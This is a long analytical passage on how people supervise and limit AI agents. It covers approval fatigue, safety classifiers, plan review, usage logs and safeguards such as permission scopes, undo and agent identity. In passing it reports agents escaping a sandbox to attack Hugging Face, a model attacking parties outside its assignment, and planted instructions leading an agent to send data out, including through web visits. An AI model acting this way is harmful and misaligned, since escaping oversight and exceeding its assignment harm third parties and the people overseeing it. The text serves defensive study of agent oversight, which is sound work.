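The August experiment showed each tester one dangerous command, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The results don't include how often either check stopped harmless commands. The best available figure for that is from Anthropic's earlier test, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using.

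If all 300 actions in the cloud-bill job went through a classifier with that error rate, it would wrongly block about one of them on average. The agent would usually find another way, so the block would cause a short delay. At the 19.8% that Ji and colleagues found, the classifier would wrongly block about 60 actions in a job with 300 safe ones. The job would pass the limit of 20 blocks about a third of the way through, and the manager would have to answer prompts again.

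### What the catch rates are worth

The earlier formula for the value of a check shows how much these differences matter. As before, the agent chooses well 75% of the time, a good choice gains 100, a harmful one loses 400, and the check costs 10. If the check never blocks good work, the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment give these values:

| Check | Harmful choices caught | Value |
|---|---|---|
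| None | 0% | −25 |
| People, on average | 13.6% | −21.4 |
| People, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | −30 |
| Classifier | 89% | 54 |

On average, human approval is barely better than no check, and after 50 prompts it is worse, because it costs more than the losses it prevents. In either case the company should do the job itself, but with the classifier it should delegate. The break-even catch rate is 35%.

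When a classifier catches most harmful choices, wrongly blocking some good ones makes little difference. If it caught 89% of harmful choices but also blocked a fifth of good ones, the value would still be 39. A low catch rate reduces the value much more. With the rates Ji and colleagues reported for unclear requests, the value falls to about −31, and it would be −16 even if wrong blocks didn't reduce the value at all. The same classifier could therefore make delegation worthwhile for a clearly worded job but not for a vague one.

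These calculations assign human and software review the same cost of 10, which probably favors human review, since people's time is expensive. They also assume the testers' habitual clicking is typical of human review. Anthropic calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company that follows this advice needs a reviewer who sees few requests and has time to read them.

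### Reviewing the plan

Some harmful choices don't look dangerous when each action is reviewed separately. Replacing a rented server with a smaller one is routine and easy to reverse, so neither a tired engineer nor a classifier that looks for destructive actions has much reason to block it. If the agent replaces every server behind the website this way, customers may have to wait at busy hours. Someone who reads the whole plan has a better chance of noticing this problem.

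Users seem to treat plans differently from approval prompts. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, though a rejection may mean only that they preferred another approach.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a controlled experiment with 248 people, gives less reason for confidence. Participants used an AI agent as a daily assistant for six tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent first wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest could only watch. Three of the six plans contained a flaw.

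Being involved didn't make people better at judging when to trust the agent. They were right about half the time whether or not they could edit the plan, because they trusted most of the bad plans as well as the good ones. Among those who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan. He and colleagues think the plans were convincing because they were well organised and covered most of what the task asked for. Correcting individual actions didn't improve people's judgement of the outcome either. Neither kind of involvement changed how much people said they trusted the agent overall.

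Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. It helped with one flawed plan, which put two currency transactions into a single step although the agent could perform only one action per step. This task always failed without editing and succeeded 10% to 13% of the time with it, so most people who could have fixed the plan didn't. Participants also damaged correct plans. On a task about setting alarms, the agent got the right result 89% to 95% of the time with its original plan, and 75% to 82% when people could edit it.

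Across all six tasks, the agent reached the right result this often:

| What participants could do | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Only watch | 54% |
| Correct actions | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

These differences could be due to chance. But involvement clearly had drawbacks, because participants reported more mental effort and less confidence in the part of the work they had been involved in.

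The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and some of its failures came from limits that newer agents don't have. The participants were also carrying out somebody else's wishes. A developer reviewing a plan for her own project knows what she wants, which may be why Anthropic's users reject so many plans. But even with better models, a person can still spoil a good plan. As the share of good plans rises, an edit is more likely to do harm and less likely to help.

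Reviewing a plan also can't settle choices that come up later. For a trip to Japan, the agent had a correct plan but often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people edit the plan made no difference. Letting them correct the agent's actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23% with the original plan, and from 3% to 22% when they could also edit the plan. Overall, about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result.

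A manager who approves "move old data to cheaper storage" has not decided which data counts as old. She could ask to see the list of folders before the agent moves anything, which would add one prompt at the point where her answer matters most.

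## Surveys and usage records of what people delegate

In most of the experiments on checking, researchers assigned the tasks. To learn what people delegate when the task is their own, researchers can survey them or examine records of what they did, but the two methods don't always give the same results. In one survey, travel was the area people most wanted to leave to AI, but users who asked a real agent for help with flights seldom had it book one.

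### What people say they would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do if the system could do all of it.

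People wanted to hand over the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average desire to delegate was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health (1.51). Personal finance was in the middle at 2.07, but opinions on it were unusually split: 17% wanted to hand over everything and almost 19% nothing.

Respondents also rated how much they would trust different parties with each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI agent alone averaged 3.02, a human worker 3.41, and a team of a person and an AI 3.43. Respondents thus trusted the team about as much as the human worker, and both more than the agent alone. When asked how far the AI should lead in such a team, they gave an average rating of 2.65.

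In some of the experiments on betrayal aversion, people trusted a machine more than a stranger. The stranger in those experiments could gain by cheating, but nothing in the survey question suggested that the human worker could.

People who trusted the agent more also wanted to delegate more to it, by about half a point on the 0-to-4 scale for each extra point of trust, after controlling for other factors. But each person answered both questions in the same sitting, so trust could increase the desire to delegate or the reverse. Hüholt and Szech found that people rated an AI's ability higher when they had a real decision to delegate to it.

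Respondents wanted to delegate more of the travel tasks than the workplace tasks, but they would pay less for help with travel. The median respondent would make a one-time payment of $5 for help with a travel task, compared with $15 for a workplace task.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but ask before confirming one. The written answers are weaker evidence for this than the conclusion suggests. In 48% of answers, people asked the AI to do the task for them, and in 66% they asked it to help or work alongside them. Some asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or overrule. Others may have taken that right for granted, but the survey can't show how many.

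Other surveys also found caution about AI. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary. In a Pew Research Center survey from the same year, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and most wanted more control over its use in their own lives. Wheeler's respondents were friendlier to AI, with 62% viewing it positively, so the wider public might delegate less than they would.

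Wheeler's scenarios were all hypothetical, and people may find out what they want to keep doing themselves only after an agent has acted. Communication was the area where the most respondents, 25%, wanted the AI to do everything. Yet all 20 students in Pochampally and colleagues' experiment objected when an agent sent an email without showing it to them first. The two groups judged different tasks, but the students were reacting to something an agent had done, rather than to a hypothetical scenario.

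### What people hand to a browser agent

Comet is a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, with a built-in agent that can click, type and fill in forms. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) classified all requests to the agent from a random sample of 100,000 people who had used it between July and October 2025. They counted only requests that led the agent to control the browser or act in another program.

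Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts, made up 36% of the requests. Learning and research made up 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. More than half of the requests were personal, and 30% were for work. The most common single task was help with course exercises.

Within most topics, people asked the agent to look for something or prepare it much more often than they asked it to commit them to anything:

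| Requests about | Looking or preparing | Committing |
|---|---|---|
| Flights and other transport | Search: 93.4% | Book: 9.5% |
| Lodging | Search: 92.9% | Book: 5.5% |
| Restaurants | Search: 73.8% | Book: 25.0% |
| Investments and banking | Search for stocks: 28.8% | Buy or sell stocks: 7.8% |
| Email | Write or edit: 32.8% | Send: 9.6% |
| Job applications | Search for jobs: 57.1% | Complete applications: 65.7% |

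A single request could involve both, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

This may not reflect reluctance to let an agent spend money or speak for its user, since people who book their own flights also search many more times than they book. To measure reluctance, researchers would need to know how many users searched with the agent and then booked by hand. The last row shows that people will hand over more than research when the remaining work is tedious and costs nothing. Users also asked the agent to delete emails or unsubscribe from mailing lists in 31% of email requests.

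The product's design may also have affected the requests. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet continues on its own once started, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. A Comet user who wants to make the final decision on a purchase may therefore leave it out of the request, while the same person using ChatGPT Agent could include it and decide when asked for approval.

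These users were also unusually keen. People who got access on the first day, mostly through a $200-a-month subscription or a waiting list, made nine times as many agent requests per person as those who joined when Comet opened to everyone.

Perplexity's later agent, Computer, does longer jobs. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions that began with nearly identical requests to Computer and to the company's search product. Computer worked for 26 minutes per session and the search product for 33 seconds. Computer's users also used a larger share of their follow-up requests to check and extend the result. They thus shifted some of their attention from the steps to supervising the outcome.

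### Who decides what in a coding session

The records from coding agents are more detailed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or the agent. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions were about details such as which files to change and which commands to run.

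On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, which is roughly the division of labour expected in delegation. But the agent made about 30% of the planning decisions, and in the cloud bill example these might include deciding what counts as a success.

The percentages also weight every decision equally. Naming a file and deleting a backup could each count as one execution decision, so a user who made only 20% of execution decisions might have made all of the important ones or none of them.

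Experts delegated more at a time. The agent took about twelve actions per message from an expert, compared with about five per message from a novice. This may seem to conflict with Logg and colleagues' finding that professional forecasters relied on an algorithm less than lay people did. One explanation is that experts can describe a job well enough for the agent to get further before it needs help. Another is that experts who distrust agents don't use Claude Code, so they don't appear in the data.

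Sessions by more skilled users also succeeded more often. Based on evidence such as passing tests, the classifier counted 15% of novice sessions as successes, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. However, it rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went well for other reasons could therefore have made its user look more expert.

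### From approving steps to watching

Claude Code users turn on full auto-approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used this setting, which lets every action go ahead without a permission prompt, about 20% of the time. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

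More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts with a user's message and ends when the agent stops.

Auto-approval and interruptions can both rise because auto-approval changes how users block an action. If the agent is about to shut down the wrong database, a user who approves every action sees the command and refuses it, while a user with auto-approval has to notice what is happening and stop the agent while it works. Anthropic interprets the figures as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

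That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that experienced users supervise as much as before, because the interruption rate leaves out everything that new users refuse at a prompt. A typical session has about four turns. If every turn is equally and independently likely to be interrupted, new users interrupt at least once in 19% of sessions and experienced users in 31%, so experienced users would still let more than two-thirds of their sessions run uninterrupted.

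Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

Watching an agent works best when mistakes take time to develop. A user can stop an agent that has spent five minutes rewriting the wrong program, but may not have time to stop it from deleting a backup, which can take a second. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, were irreversible. At that rate, a job of 300 actions would include two or three irreversible ones. A user could approve those in advance and watch the rest.

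The user also has to be watching what the agent does. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and found that nearly 29% of the company's own staff ran five or more agents at once at some point in a week in June. Someone running that many can't follow each one closely. Running five or more was much rarer outside OpenAI, and about two-thirds of users with business accounts never ran two at the same time.

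On Anthropic's API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Tasks that leave the most choices open may therefore get the least checking per choice. Both percentages are probably too high, because the classifier used to measure involvement sometimes registered it where there was none.

The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approval from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, and some newcomers may not have changed the setting. A permission classifier is now the default, so the same measurement would mean something different today.

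### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also return a decision to the user. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Across all tasks, 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% were to ask about a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to seek approval before an action.

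An agent that asks good questions needs less supervision. If it asks whether it may sign a three-year commitment, the manager doesn't have to watch for that decision. But Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Counting questions also doesn't measure how often the agent should have asked and didn't. The agents in Huang and colleagues' study, for example, usually finished the job even when the constraints were unclear.

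Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall is compatible with the higher interruption rate among experienced users, because that finding compares customers with different amounts of practice, while the staff figures cover a single company as its agent improved.

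The staff figures are better evidence of earned trust than the auto-approval figures, because results improved while supervision fell. They are still limited, since Anthropic's staff are not typical users and the company used its own model to judge which tasks had succeeded.

### Reviewing agents' code over time

People can also supervise an agent by checking its finished work. In open-source software, an agent submits a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, and a person reviews it before it becomes part of the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in the first seven months of 2025. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews.

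The reviewers became more approving with experience and wrote less:

| | First tenth of their reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The trend wasn't universal. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews, 52% became more approving and 28% less.

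Reviewers becoming more lenient in general is unlikely to explain why approval of agents' pull requests rose, because approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either. Better agents should also win more approvals from new reviewers, but a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did, which is evidence against better agents alone causing the rise.

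Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from good results to trust the agents more, felt pressure from a growing backlog, or started approving out of habit. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which is consistent with a backlog but doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. Yu and colleagues favour habit combined with a heavier workload, because reviewers whose approvals rose also tended to comment less. They argue that reviewers who had learned from good results to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

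This argument is weak because the number of comments depends partly on how many faults a reviewer finds. Someone who reads just as carefully but finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less. Reviewers who also assign work to the agents may have learned to write better instructions, so their approval rates would rise with experience because the code had improved. Researchers would need to know the quality of the approved code to settle the matter, and the data don't include a measure of it.

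A second analysis of the same reviewers gives a little more reason to doubt that they had stopped paying attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether their comments became less informative, using four measures, including how often comments referred to specific code or asked for a specific action. It found no steady decline in any of them. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these were about as specific as before. The analysis doesn't cover faults that nobody commented on.

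### Earned trust, habit or fatigue

Everyone in these records chose to use an agent. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of people active on personal OpenAI accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17% of those on business accounts and almost all OpenAI staff. Someone who dislikes an agent and quits after one try adds little to the data, while a satisfied user adds hundreds of sessions. Average trust could therefore rise with experience even if no individual's trust changed.

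Many more Codex users now delegate large tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled personal users sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. The sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data, and the figures don't measure how closely users check the results.

Most of the evidence also comes from coding, which accounts for nearly half of the agent actions on Anthropic's API. A programmer can test the agent's work and can usually restore the previous version. A manager who asks for a market analysis may have to redo much of it to find an error, so she has less evidence for deciding how much to trust the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) adds that most usage studies draw on American platforms. The study of 400,000 sessions leaves out automated use, where there may be nobody to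 step in.

Even within coding, a rising approval rate doesn't show whether people have good reason to trust the agent, approve out of habit or are tired. In Anthropic's controlled test, people became less likely to block a clearly dangerous command as they saw more prompts. Fatigue or habit explains this better than earned trust, because an agent's good record is no reason to approve an obviously destructive command.

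A company could run a similar test on its own reviewers by occasionally adding a change with a known fault and removing it before it does harm. If experienced reviewers catch as many of these faults as they used to, their shorter reviews are probably a sensible way to save time. If they catch fewer only after a long run of reviews, fatigue is the more likely cause, and shorter shifts might help. If they miss faults even on the first review of the morning, rest won't be enough.

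## Permission limits, undo, identity and liability

Reviewers get tired and miss things, so a company may want some controls that work even when no one is paying attention. It can build these into the systems around the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such controls to roundabouts and speed cameras, which affect every driver, however well trained.

These controls reduce a principal's uncertainty in different ways. Locking the backups away prevents the agent from deleting them. Keeping a spare copy reduces the loss if the agent does delete them, and a log lets the principal see what happened. Most of the evidence is from designs and engineering tests, which can show that a control works as designed but seldom show how much harm it prevents in practice.

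### Permission limits

A company can tell its agent not to delete backups, or it can give the agent a login that lacks permission to delete them. The restricted login protects the backups even if the agent misunderstands the instruction, or ignores it because it treats deleting backups as the best way to save money.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about an agent that books flights. A traveller could put a credit card number and a budget in the agent's instructions, but would then depend on the agent to keep to the budget and not be tricked. The paper favours having the booking service hold the card and enforce the spending limit.

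Permissions can be quite narrow. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggest allowing an agent only particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database, and opening sensitive systems to it only for the length of the task. CloudWeaver, a system that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, describe, gives each agent session a local view of the company's cloud resources. For the cloud-bill job, a company might set these limits:

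| Limit | What it rules out | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| It can't delete backups or logs | Saving money by deleting them | Move other data to slow storage |
| It can stop machines but not delete them | Losing a machine's disk for good | Stop the machine that runs the quarterly accounts |
| Its new commitments can't exceed $5,000 in total | A three-year contract | Waste up to $5,000 |
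| Its password expires on Friday evening | Changes at the weekend, when nobody is there | Make any permitted change before then |

If the spending cap applied to each purchase instead of the total, the agent could make ten purchases of $4,900 and commit the company to $49,000. A time limit helps against mistakes that build up slowly, but an agent that can delete one file a second could still delete 3,600 files under a one-hour limit.

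These limits don't stop the agent from choosing badly among the actions it can still take. For example, it could replace every server behind the website with a smaller one without exceeding any limit.

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent's actions affect only a copy of the real systems. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) recommends a "copy-on-write" version, in which the agent reads the real files but the software diverts any change to a private copy. The company can then review the changes before applying them, so the sandbox both limits the loss and shows what the agent would do. It can't show everything. For example, a copy of a website has no customers, so it won't show how the real site slows down at busy hours. Agents can also escape from a sandbox, as OpenAI found when agents in a supposedly isolated test attacked Hugging Face.

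Narrow permissions can also make an agent less competent. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes 900 experiments by de Castro and colleagues in which language models tried to repair faults in a mobile phone network. With access to tools, their average success rate rose from 10.9% to 61.1%. The experiments didn't test permission limits, but they show how much an agent's competence can depend on what it can access. A company may therefore do better to give an agent broad permission to read and narrow permission to make changes, provided that the agent can't send what it reads outside the company.

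### What undo can restore

Being able to undo a mistake makes the loss smaller, and so lowers the chance of success that a principal needs before delegating. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. The examples here come from the cloud-bill job:

| Class | What it takes to undo | Example | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading an invoice | 62.1% |
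| Restorable | Writing back the earlier state | Changing a setting whose old value the company has kept | 5.8% |
| Compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Cancelling a commitment for a fixed fee | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Getting back into an account the agent has locked | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | Nothing works | Deleting the only backup | 21.5% |

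The last figure doesn't conflict with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, because agents use some tools far more often than others. The figure also depends on judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the ratings with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo, and only six moved to one that is easier to undo.

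An undo is exact only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. An official undo command may not restore everything. In Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, the documented way to reverse a saved change worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of an unfinished merge.

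Undo can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had a simulated agent edit a file, added a later edit by somebody else, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. They repeated this with four versions of the text:

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved copy | Erased the later work | Erased the later work |
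| Restore only if nothing has changed since | Kept the later work and the agent's edit | Kept the later work and the agent's edit |
| Compare the versions and merge them | Removed only the agent's edit | Stopped and left the file alone |

In a similar case with a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row that somebody had added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a test that only compares the result with the original would count this as a success. Likewise, a company that restores Monday's cloud settings on Thursday may remove a security fix that an engineer made on Tuesday.

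### Messages, payments and disclosures

A company can delete a message from its server, but the people who have read it still know what it said. If an agent sends customers' addresses to the wrong firm, restoring the company's own files won't undo the disclosure. The company can hold outgoing emails for an hour so that it has a chance to cancel them before they are sent.

Payments are somewhat easier to undo because the recipient can send the money back, though they may not want to. Chan and colleagues point out that online merchants would find demand hard to predict if customers' agents kept cancelling orders. The law can help, as it does for American consumers who dispute fraudulent card payments.

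*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that the ability to reverse an agent's decisions is the rarest of the capabilities it examines, and rarer still for outside effects such as payments and deletions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but this may not undo the agent's effects on the outside world. If a company rewinds an agent to a point before it paid an invoice, the agent no longer has a record of the payment and may pay again. A system called ACRFence keeps a separate list of irreversible effects to limit such repeats.

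Nobody can undo a disclosure, so the control has to come before it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of a Claude model to see when different rules would have made it stop and ask a person. In 29 runs, planted instructions had led the agent to carry out an attack that the researchers could trace to one action. A rule that distinguishes only between reading and writing would have stopped 18 of those actions. All 29 would have been stopped by a rule that, once the agent had read any data, treated every action that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination was on an approved list.

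The stricter rule would have triggered only nine more approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 instead of 1,895). All of the improvement came from treating web visits as possible leaks. A visit looks like reading, but the requested address can carry data out. Approval requests only protect against dangerous commands if the person refuses them, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

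### Staged changes

A company can also try a change on a small scale first and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends that an agent work out what depends on a system, preview the change where possible, make it on a limited scale, and then test whether the service still works. If the test fails, the software reverses the change. The provider's confirmation that the command succeeded isn't enough, because the service may still be down.

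To reduce the cloud bill, the agent could replace one of 20 servers with a smaller one and wait a week. If pages took more than two seconds to load at the busiest hour, the system would switch back to the larger server. The company would risk at most a week of slow pages from one server, and it would learn how the smaller one performs with real customer traffic.

STRATUS, a system of agents that repair cloud services, builds undo into every repair. According to *POLAR* (2026), it first saves the state of the system, and an "undo agent" then lists the actions taken and reverses them if a score for the severity of the problem gets worse. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* reports that STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. Undo may have helped by letting STRATUS try another repair after one failed, but the agents also differed in other ways.

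The guarantee that STRATUS won't leave things worse depends on several conditions, including that nobody else changes the same systems in the meantime. A colleague's edit broke this condition in Waghmare and Sufi's file test. Companies that run such agents in real operations have reported good results, but all of these reports come from the companies that built the agents. One of these agents, DualLane, had an agent-induced error rate of 7.1% after more than a year in use, so needing to undo an agent's actions is not unusual.

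A trial also has to last long enough. The machine that runs the quarterly accounts will look idle for weeks, so switching it off for one week will reveal no problems. The company should keep the stopped machine until the next quarter has ended, even though its disk will cost a little.

Making agents' actions easy to undo may make people careless. Chan and colleagues warn that if someone else bore the cost of reversing mistakes, developers would have less reason to build good oversight and users less reason to watch their agents. They suggest making users pay part of that cost, as insurers do with a deductible.

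### Splitting a task until its parts can be verified

A principal also needs a way to check whether the finished work is any good, which permission limits and undo don't provide. The central rule in *Intelligent AI Delegation* is that an agent or a person should hand over a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, they should keep splitting the task until each part suits an available check, such as an automatic test or a mathematical proof. Tomašev and colleagues call this "contract-first decomposition".

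Parts of the cloud-bill job suit the rule well. "Move these 40 folders to cheaper storage without losing a file" is easy to verify, because a program can compare the files before and after. Measuring how fast the website loads isn't much harder.

Other parts of a task are hard to split into pieces that a person can check. Suppose the agent has to decide whether to sign a three-year commitment for a discount. A person can verify the discount in a minute, but not whether the company will still need the capacity in three years. One of the pieces will contain that forecast however finely the agent splits the question.

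The parts may also pass their tests while the whole fails. Suppose ten servers share the website's traffic, and the agent tests a half-sized replacement for each in turn. Every test succeeds because the other nine servers are still full-sized and take the extra load. Once all ten are half-sized, the site fails at the first busy hour. A test of the complete site would catch this, but someone has to think of it. Someone also has to notice if the list of parts omits activity logs, since the agent could then delete them and still pass every test. The rule therefore has the same limit as any set of instructions, which is that it can't cover everything.

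Small errors also add up. If each of ten parts is right 98% of the time after passing its check, and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only 82% of the time.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise much of this. They give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify, and say such work needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. For matters of taste, such as logo design, they want a person to set the standard and give feedback along the way.

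They also propose a procedure for disputes. Whoever takes on the task deposits a bond, and the principal can challenge the result within a set period by depositing a matching sum. If an automatic procedure can't settle the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses the money. This could settle who pays for a poor market analysis, but the panel would find the analysis as hard to judge as the principal did. Some errors would come to light only after the challenge period, when the bond could no longer be claimed and only the agent's reputation could suffer.

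The rule would forbid much of the delegation people most want if it were applied strictly. It is more useful for deciding which parts of a job need a person's attention. The manager can leave the storage and the servers to the agent and automatic tests, and spend her own time on the three-year commitment. Even dividing the job this way takes some effort, and Tomašev and colleagues would skip the whole procedure for tasks that are short, predictable and unimportant.

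### Chains of agents

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent, which may do the same. Suppose a company's agent delegates file storage to a specialist agent, which hires a third to compress old files. The company has no agreement with the third agent and may not know it exists.

When one agent delegates to another, it should pass on only the permissions the second agent needs. If the first can change 40 folders but gives the second access to only the six it needs, a mistake by the second agent, or by any agent it delegates to, can damage at most six. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would prevent any agent from granting more access than it holds. It also recommends time limits on permissions and requires a way to withdraw them.

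Monitoring is harder to delegate down a chain of agents. In Tomašev and colleagues' design, each agent watches the one it hired and sends a signed report up the chain, and the company judges how well its own agent watches others. A signature shows who wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true, so the company still has to trust an agent's account of work the company never saw.

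Long chains of agents can also carry a mistake further than a single agent would. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. If every agent passes on any request that breaks no explicit rule, a small misunderstanding at the top can reach the bottom unquestioned. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but its purpose is unclear.

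Liability passes from one contract to the next. If the compression ruins the files, the company claims against the supplier of its own agent, who can then claim against the next supplier. To keep it clear who is responsible, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. Since the agent has no money, its operator must pay for any liability it accepts.

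Tomašev and colleagues would also give agents reputations, so that a principal can know something about agents she has never used. The simplest version is a permanent record of completed jobs, but an agent could improve its record by taking only easy ones, and 500 perfect file conversions are little evidence of how it would handle a cloud bill. They therefore prefer a collection of signed statements about particular skills. Agents with good reputations would face fewer restrictions, which makes it more important that the records are accurate. If an agent cheats and nobody notices, the job may be recorded as a success and the agent given more freedom because of it.

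### Agent identity

A reputation is useful only if people can tell which agent it belongs to. Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each *instance* of an agent, a copy that works for a particular user with its own memory and tools. The ID could link to a person or company that is accountable for the agent, as a number plate links a car to its owner. The name need not be public, and a trusted third party could release it if someone were harmed.

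South and colleagues propose that an agent present a credential when it uses a website or other service. The credential would identify the agent and the user who sent it, list what the agent is allowed to do, and carry a cryptographic signature so that the service can verify this information. They give the example of a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary account. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a doctor can. But the agent can't process video, so it bases a diagnosis on the written notes alone and adds a standard warning, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

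Existing login systems don't fit agents well. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0, which lets people give an app access to things like their calendar, assumes that a person is there to consent and that the permission passes along only one step. Companies that use OAuth unchanged for agents tend to let the agent act under the user's own login or give it a very broad key. The log may then show an employee's name whether she or her agent deleted a file. There is still no standard format for recording a chain of delegation.

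An ID can also carry certificates, for example that an outside auditor has tested the agent. A certificate is only as reliable as its certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. Chan and colleagues add that a claim about an agent's behaviour may go out of date the longer the agent runs.

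A model update can make an agent's record misleading. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 990 of 1,000 jobs when its supplier replaces the model. The new version succeeds in only 40 of its first 50 jobs, or 80%, but the agent's overall success rate is still 98.1%. Real models can also differ sharply in behaviour. In tests by the British AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra attacked parties outside its assignment far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

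*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes using the agent's exact program code as its identity, with a cryptographic proof that nobody has replaced it. An updated program would then be a new agent with no history. This is more accurate than keeping the same name across updates, but it would discard useful evidence after every trivial correction. A sensible compromise is to keep a separate record for each version and repeat the trial runs on a copy of the company's systems whenever the model changes.

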